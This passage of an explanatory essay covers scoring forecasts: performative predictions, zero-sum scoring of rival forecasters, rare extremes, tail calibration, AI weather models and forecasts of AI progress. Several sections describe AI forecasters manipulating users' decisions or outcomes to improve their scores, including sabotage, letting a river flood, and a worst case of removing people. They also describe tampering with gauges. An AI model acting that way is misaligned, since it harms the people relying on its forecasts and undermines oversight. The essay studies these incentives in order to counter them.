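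Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, in which the forecast had a randomly chosen linear influence on the outcome probabilities. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The simulated forecasters knew exactly how much influence they had, which real forecasters rarely do.

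For yes/no events, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the scorer likes, but only by making accuracy count far more at some probabilities than at others. If the true chance can move as much as the forecast does, keeping the error within one percentage point makes accuracy near two-thirds count about 4,000 times as much as accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but the model also includes audits.

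Developers can train an AI forecaster to ignore its own influence on outcomes. They hold the outcome probabilities fixed at the values the last forecast produced, find the best forecast for those probabilities, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle at a value that matches the probability it produces. In the bank example, they move to 10% if they start below 60% and to 90% if they start above it. The system then does not favor either value, but what happens to the bank depends on where training began.

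Some forecasts prevent the events they predict. Suppose a river has an 80% chance of flooding if a gate stays shut and a 10% chance if it opens, and the authority opens the gate whenever the published forecast exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% lowers the chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no published forecast can be right. Scoring the model on whether the river floods would penalise it for a useful warning. The authority should ask for separate forecasts with the gate open and with it shut, which brings back the problems of forecasts about actions.

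Choosing forecasters by their record can favour those that influence outcomes, even if none of them intends to. Hudson lists selection pressures, including economic competition, among the ways AI systems might come to make manipulative forecasts. If two newspapers cover similar banks and one publishes a 100% chance of failure while the other publishes 10%, the more alarming newspaper will tend to have the better record. Hudson worries that very capable systems might push the world towards being more predictable, in the worst case by leaving no people in it.

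### Scoring rivals against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters about every action and reward each with its own score minus the others' average score. These rewards always add up to zero, much as Metaculus' peer scores do. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best.

Suppose two forecasters both know that the town has a 60% chance of staying dry with a higher levee and a 20% chance with dredging. If both report honestly, the authority raises the levee and their scores are equal, so each has a net score of zero. If one reports 10% for the levee, the authority still believes the other's 60% and raises it. The liar then scores 0.51 on average and its rival 0.76, which gives the liar a net score of −0.25. Neither forecaster would gain from getting the authority to dredge, because the more predictable outcome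 would raise both scores equally.

Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the authority takes the best action and every forecast about that action is honest. The authority doesn't need to choose at random or assign a value to each outcome. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Forecasts about untaken actions may still be wrong, because the scheme removes the incentive to lie about them but doesn't reward honesty. An authority that also needs those forecasts can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

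The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Real forecasters know different things, so believing the most favourable forecast can let the worst forecaster determine the decision. If one forecaster wrongly gives dredging a 70% chance, the authority will dredge. The authority could average the forecasts instead. Hudson's result still holds under averaging for two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, but averaging can reward deception when the forecasters know different things.

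For example, suppose both forecasters give the town a 60% chance of staying dry if the authority raises the levee. For dredging, one wrongly forecasts 50%, while the other knows that the true figure is 20%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 60% for the levee and 35% for dredging, so the authority raises the levee and neither forecaster gains on the other. If it instead reports 0% for the levee, the levee's average falls to 30% and the authority dredges. The better-informed forecaster then expects to gain 0.09 points from its rival's mistake, while the town loses most of its chance of staying dry. The incentive to misreport is the same as in the solar market.

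Hudson acknowledges that the assumption of shared knowledge still needs to be relaxed, and offers experiments as partial reassurance. The experiments trained small models to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions while a simulated user chose actions based on the forecasts. Models trained in the ordinary way became accurate about the actions they steered the user towards and less accurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained on zero-sum scores grew more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned it.

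The ordinary training in these experiments directly rewarded the models for influencing the user's choice, so the results don't show how often manipulation would arise without that reward. The models also forecast an artificial world, and Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data. Zero-sum scoring is worth trying where several independent forecasters have much the same information. It offers less protection if one company owns all the forecasters and has its own reasons to want the channel dredged.

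### Forecasters who can change the result

A forecaster may also be able to influence the event. Under the quadratic score, someone who forecast a 95% chance of a flood gets 0.9 points more if the river floods than if it doesn't. This difference shrinks as the forecast approaches 50%, where it is zero. If the forecaster is paid 100 per point, the 0.9 points are worth 90, too little to tempt almost anyone to damage a levee. But if the top scorer wins a contract worth 200,000, a single flood could decide who gets it.

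Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Shi and others that designs scores for forecasters who can influence events, so that only helpful actions can raise a forecaster's score. The quadratic score with a one-point bonus for a dry town has this property. A forecaster who gave the town a chance p of staying dry scores 2p points more if it stays dry than if it floods, so causing a flood never raises the score. The bonus doesn't help in a contest, because every contestant receives it and their relative positions stay the same.

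Zero-sum scoring has the same weakness. If one forecaster gives the town a 20% chance of staying dry and its rival gives 60%, a flood puts the first forecaster 0.32 points ahead, while a dry season leaves it 0.48 points behind. It would therefore gain 0.8 points by causing a flood in a season that would otherwise be dry. Under its assumptions, Hudson's scheme stops forecasters from profiting by steering the decision, but they can still profit by sabotage when their forecasts differ.

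Changing the recorded result is often easier than changing the event. A modeller who forecast a flood could splash the sensor on the town gauge, and one who forecast a dry week could argue that the sensor was faulty. The scorer can require two gauges to agree, keep forecasters away from both, and publish the raw readings. The scorer should also keep the reward for any one question below the likely cost of tampering with its result.

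An AI system that controls the relief gate while forecasting the river could improve its forecasting score by keeping the river predictable, even if that meant letting it flood. The authority should judge such a system by how well it protects the valley, and leave the weeks when it operated the gate out of its forecasting record.

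## Rare and extreme events

The insurer's worst year would be one in which the river overflowed the levee. Suppose the true probability of this is 1% a year, independently of other years. One model forecasts 1% every year and another forecasts 0.1%. For a house worth 200,000, the first forecast implies an expected loss of 2,000 a year and the second a loss of 200. An insurer that used the second model would charge about a tenth of what it needed.

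### How many questions a 1% event takes

The probability that a hundred such questions all resolve as no is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The table shows how the two models score in that case and in the next two.

| Events in 100 questions | Probability | Brier score, 1% model | Brier score, 0.1% model | Total log score, 1% model | Total log score, 0.1% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0.00010 | 0.000001 | −1.01 | −0.10 |
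| 1 | 37.0% | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | −5.60 | −7.01 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.01970 | 0.01996 | −10.20 | −13.91 |

Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one model forecasts 1% while another forecasts 0.1%. If a century passes without a flood, the 0.1% model has the better Brier and log scores, even though it is wrong. A single flood in that century puts the 1% model ahead on both. Over longer records, the 0.1% model leads on the Brier score whenever floods happen in fewer than 0.55% of years, and on the log score whenever they happen in fewer than 0.39%. After 1,000 yearly forecasts, it still has a 6.6% chance of leading on the Brier score and a 1% chance of leading on the log score.

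Showing that the lead isn't luck takes longer. With the Brier score, the 1% model gains 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.0179 on its rival when the event happens and loses 0.000099 when it doesn't. Its average gain is

0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.00179. The earlier formula for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level then gives

n = (2.8 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 3,800

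With the log score, the 1% model gains ln 10 = 2.303 when the event happens and loses 0.00905 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so the same formula gives about 2,100 questions. At one question a year, the insurer would need 3,800 or 2,100 years. Both figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough here because that many questions would include only about 38 or 21 events.

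### When one event ruins a log score

The log score needs fewer questions because it responds to the ratio between the two probabilities, which is ten here, while the Brier score responds to the difference, which is less than one percentage point. But the log score's penalty has no limit. If the event happens, the penalty is 4.6 points for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 13.8 for one in a million. For a forecast of zero it is infinite, and no later forecasts can make up for it. Lowering a forecast from 0.1% to zero gains a model only 0.001 points on each question that resolves as no.

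A forecast may give an event zero probability because of the way the forecast is computed, even if nobody believes the event is impossible. Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of runs called an ensemble. If they use the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability, an event that occurs in none of 50 runs gets exactly zero. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, examined the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. In 39–45% of the cases in which the temperature broke a local record, it was higher than in every run. The raw ensemble gave no probability to temperatures that high, and a single such case would have made its log score infinitely bad.

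### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasts after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case, among others, to introduce a general problem. If scorers look only at disasters that happened, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster. In the levee example, a model that gave a 100% chance of flooding every year would get a perfect score on the flood years and beat the model that was right.

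The problem also affects forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster can predict and a part that nobody can. The unpredictable part accounts for two-thirds of the variance. One forecaster reports the predictable part exactly, another always reports the long-run average, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the predictable part. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

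| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. When an outcome is very large, the unpredictable part was probably large too, and no honest forecast could have included it. In this simulation the perfect forecast is on average only a third of the outcome, so a perfect forecaster seems to get worse as events become more extreme. Its forecasts fall short by an average of 2 when the outcome is 3 and by 4 when the outcome is 6.

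*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out by noon. Sorting the cases by outcome before scoring them biases the result. Sorting them by forecast is safe, so the insurer can evaluate forecasts by how often floods followed those above 5%, but not by how high the forecasts were before floods.

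### Scores that focus on extremes

A scorer who cares mostly about extremes can use a threshold-weighted score, which covers every case but counts errors only beyond a threshold chosen in advance. For a forecast of a quantity, this means computing the continuous ranked probability score but adding up only the part above the threshold. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the example of a place where the record temperature is 40°C and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The table shows that forecast's weighted score for two outcomes and adds two other forecasts. Lower scores are better.

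| Forecast | Temperature reaches 43°C | Temperature reaches 38°C |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 41°C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| No chance of passing 40°C | 3.00 | 0 |
| Exactly 45°C | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Missed records count against forecasters in the first column and false alarms count against them in the second, so they can no longer win by always predicting disaster. The score stays proper because the threshold doesn't depend on the outcome. For a yes/no version, the scorer can use the Brier score for whether the temperature will pass 40°C.

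The most obvious limit of weighting is that it adds no events to the record. Lerch and colleagues point to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which suggests that the ordinary log score is a better test than a weighted score of which of two forecasts is right. A weighted score also ignores everything below the threshold, so the scorer still needs an ordinary score alongside it.

Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, a forecast can have the wrong tail (the far end of the distribution, where the extremes lie) and still have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. For example, if an event has a true chance of one in a million, a forecast of zero worsens the expected Brier score by only 10⁻¹². *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

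### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, with two comparisons above a high threshold. The first compares the predicted and actual number of events above the threshold. If a model's probabilities of a peak above five metres add up to four over ten years and the river passes five metres eight times, the model gives such peaks half the probability it should. The second compares the heights of the peaks above five metres with the range of heights the model predicted above that level. If most of the peaks fall near the top of the range, the model underestimates the severity of extreme floods.

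A forecaster can pass the check on occurrence and fail the one on severity, or the reverse. If it always gives extreme peaks half their true probability but spreads that probability correctly over the possible heights, it passes only on severity. If it predicts the right number of extreme peaks over the years but puts them in the wrong weeks, it passes only on occurrence, because its forecast for the week of a big flood is usually too mild.

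Allen and colleagues compared ways of turning the European centre's ensemble into one-day rainfall forecasts, using 81,548 forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two of the methods corrected the ensemble statistically, one by fitting a logistic distribution and the other by fitting a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. The logistic forecasts were about 1% more accurate by the ordinary score and would have passed standard checks of reliability, but they gave far too little probability to heavy rain. The extreme value forecasts were well calibrated both overall and in the tail, so they would have been the better choice for flood warnings despite their slightly worse overall score.

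Good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration in the tail, or the reverse. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for tail errors to the training objective.

As with ordinary calibration, a forecast that always gives the long-run distribution passes the test. The test also requires enough extreme outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The rainfall study probably had about 400 at its highest threshold, 15 millimetres in a day, while the insurer's hundred years would contain about one.

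### AI weather models and broken records

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on how well AI models forecast extremes, because every year brings thousands of local records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physical model. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

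Over all cases, two of the AI models generally predicted temperature better than HRES, and all three predicted wind better, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and the further the temperature passed the previous record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

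Their main comparison selects cases by outcome, which exposes it to the forecaster's dilemma. They knew this and added checks that count false alarms, in which HRES still did better. But the models they tested were trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible futures, while HRES simulates a single possible future. As in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, even a perfect forecast of the average will fall further short the more extreme the outcome. The growing errors are therefore not enough to show a cap.

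That study's lead author then helped to re-examine the question in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022, using the same records for every score. The table shows the results for heat records.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
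|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When scored only on the records that occurred, HRES generally had the lowest squared error. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, it did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. The results differ mostly because the first score ignores false alarms, while the second penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. That weighting would not suit users who fear floods more than needless evacuations. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that the AI models had more potential in most cases. That potential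 is how well the forecasts perform after an ideal correction fitted to the test data, so users can't count on getting all of it.

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which allow a fairer comparison. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them against the European centre's physical ensemble on the weather of 2022. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' weighted scores for heat records were 18–34% better than the physical ensemble's. At two standard deviations beyond the old record, the advantage grew to 55–62%. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest model did 29% worse than the physical ensemble on wind records.

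The largest of these figures is based on the least evidence. Only 28 heat cases passed the most extreme threshold, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Three of the four AI models did worse than the physical ensemble on those cases. They scored better overall because the physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the false alarms hurt its score heavily. For cold, 203 cases passed the most extreme threshold, and all four AI models did better than the physical ensemble both on those cases and overall.

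Wessel and colleagues found a similar advantage in two AI ensembles. Their Brier scores for record heat three days ahead were 24% and 21% better than the physical ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, only 9–21% of record temperatures were higher than all their runs predicted. A standard statistical correction reduced this share to about the same level for the physical ensemble but improved its Brier score by only 14%.

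The comparison also depends on which data are used to represent what happened. Wessel and colleagues used the European centre's own estimate of current conditions, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead and did worse than the physical ensemble on records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, they were ahead again, by 10% and 7%. The two studies also disagree about the physical ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast them far too often. The studies used different outcome data, grids and thresholds.

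So the claim that AI can't forecast record temperatures is largely untrue of newer models, at least for the one year that both studies cover. These results don't show that AI can forecast a kind of weather that is missing from its training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. Zhang and colleagues cite two cases that also suggest that forecasts depend on similar weather in the training data. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar weather elsewhere. Another model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms.

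### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress raise the question of how to judge a run of surprises. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.

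The article counts that forecast as a failure, but the outcome is less settled. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Whether this claim resolves the question as yes depends on the question's rules, such as whether mathematicians must first accept the proof. Even a clear yes would be modest evidence on its own, favouring a forecaster who said 20% over one who said 5% by only four to one.

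Some experts see no special problem in the underestimates from 2022 to 2026. Events given a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and AI capabilities tend to advance together, so the underestimates may amount to one error counted many times. For example, suppose forecasters give each of 20 advances a 5% chance. If the advances are independent, five or more will happen in only about one in 400 such sets. If all 20 depend on whether one new training method works, there is a 5% chance that all of them will happen.

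This reply explains many surprises in one year better than it explains surprises year after year. Forecasters who underestimated progress in 2022 could have raised their estimates for 2023. If each year's surprise had a 20% chance given everything already known, the chance of four in a row would be 0.16%.

A list of AI advances that forecasters wrongly thought unlikely selects cases by outcome, because it leaves out the advances they rightly thought unlikely. A fair test would include every AI question that a group answered in a given period, with its resolution, and count each year as roughly one observation. Without such a test, repeated underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to suspect a bias, but they don't show how large it is.

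One possible cause is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, which may work badly in a field that is speeding up. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't correct for this, because it merely raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Anyone choosing among models should therefore score questions about AI separately and give little weight to a good record on elections or prices.

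### Distant horizons

Forecasts about the distant future have the same shortage of outcomes. A century contains only four separate periods of 25 years. Asking a hundred questions about 2051 only partly solves this, because one war or one new technology could decide many of the answers at once.

Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but people made those forecasts, so it provides no evidence about AI. The ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to forecast them. Researchers would have to rule out leakage across decades of text, and they would still be testing the system on only one course of history.

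For slow changes, the insurer can ask for forecasts at one, two and five years as well as 25, and see how quickly accuracy falls. If a model's forecasts of the riverbed's height are no better than a simple trend line after five years, there is no reason to trust them at 25. Good results at five years are weaker evidence about the 25-year forecasts than poor results are, particularly for sudden events such as a dam failure.

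### What to use when the record is too short

The insurer should first check whether the choice of model affects its decision. The two models lead to different decisions only when a flood barrier's yearly cost is between 0.1% and 1% of the loss it would prevent in a flood. Below that range the barrier is worth buying under either forecast, and above it the barrier is worth buying under neither.

If the choice matters, milder events provide the most evidence. If the wrong model also gives a tenth of the true probability to a lower water level that the river passes 10% of the time, detecting the error takes about 350 questions with the Brier score or 190 with the log score, less than a tenth as many as for the levee. The insurer can also score forecasts of precursors, such as how wet the soil is or whether water is seeping through the levee. These results are a good guide to performance on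 severe floods as long as the same process causes both mild and severe ones. The logistic rainfall forecasts did well on ordinary days but failed on extreme ones, so the insurer should reject a model that fails on mild events but still be cautious about trusting one that passes.

Pooling similar places also shortens the wait. If a hundred valleys each have an independent 1% chance per year of a flood over the levee, collecting the 2,100 questions takes 21 years instead of 2,100. But one storm can flood many valleys, and a correlation of 0.1 between the valleys' score differences raises the wait to about 230 years. Pooled scores also measure a model's average performance, so they may not reveal a fault that affects only the insurer's valley.

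Forecasts can be checked for logical consistency without any outcomes. A consistent model can't give a flood of at least six metres a higher probability than a flood of at least five. If it gives each week of the year a 0.1% chance of a flood over the levee, its forecast for the whole year must lie between 0.1% and 5.2%. An inconsistency proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that gives every disaster a probability of zero is also consistent.

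An expert can also inspect how the model works, or feed it more rain than the valley has ever had and see whether the predicted water level keeps rising. For AI models, Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the model to see whether it can still forecast them, or testing it on extremes from climate simulations. Such tests are good at finding events that a model can't predict at all, but much worse at showing whether the right probability is 1% or 0.1%. The reliability of results from simulations also depends on how accurate the simulator is.

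Using several models limits the error from one that is badly wrong. The average of two forecasts is never less than half the higher one. If one model correctly forecasts 1% and another forecasts 0.1%, the average is 0.55%, which is too low by a factor of about two instead of ten. Averaging works best when the models are of different types. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data, and recommend running physical and AI models in parallel. Averaging can't help with an event that every model leaves out.

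Finally, the chooser can refuse to act on a very low probability when the only evidence for it is that the event is absent from the record. If a flood has a 3% chance of happening each year, a century will pass without one about 5% of the time, so a century without floods can't by itself justify a forecast of 0.1%. Setting a minimum of 0.1% for every forecast also limits the log score penalty if the event happens, and worsens the score by at most 0.001 points on each question that resolves as no.

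Choosing a minimum probability takes judgement, preferably based on how often comparable disasters have happened elsewhere. A minimum can also mislead when there are many questions, because 0.1% a year for each of a thousand different disasters implies an average of one disaster a year. A minimum of 1% would give the insurer's two models identical forecasts, so the scorer should keep the original forecasts and apply any minimum to a copy.
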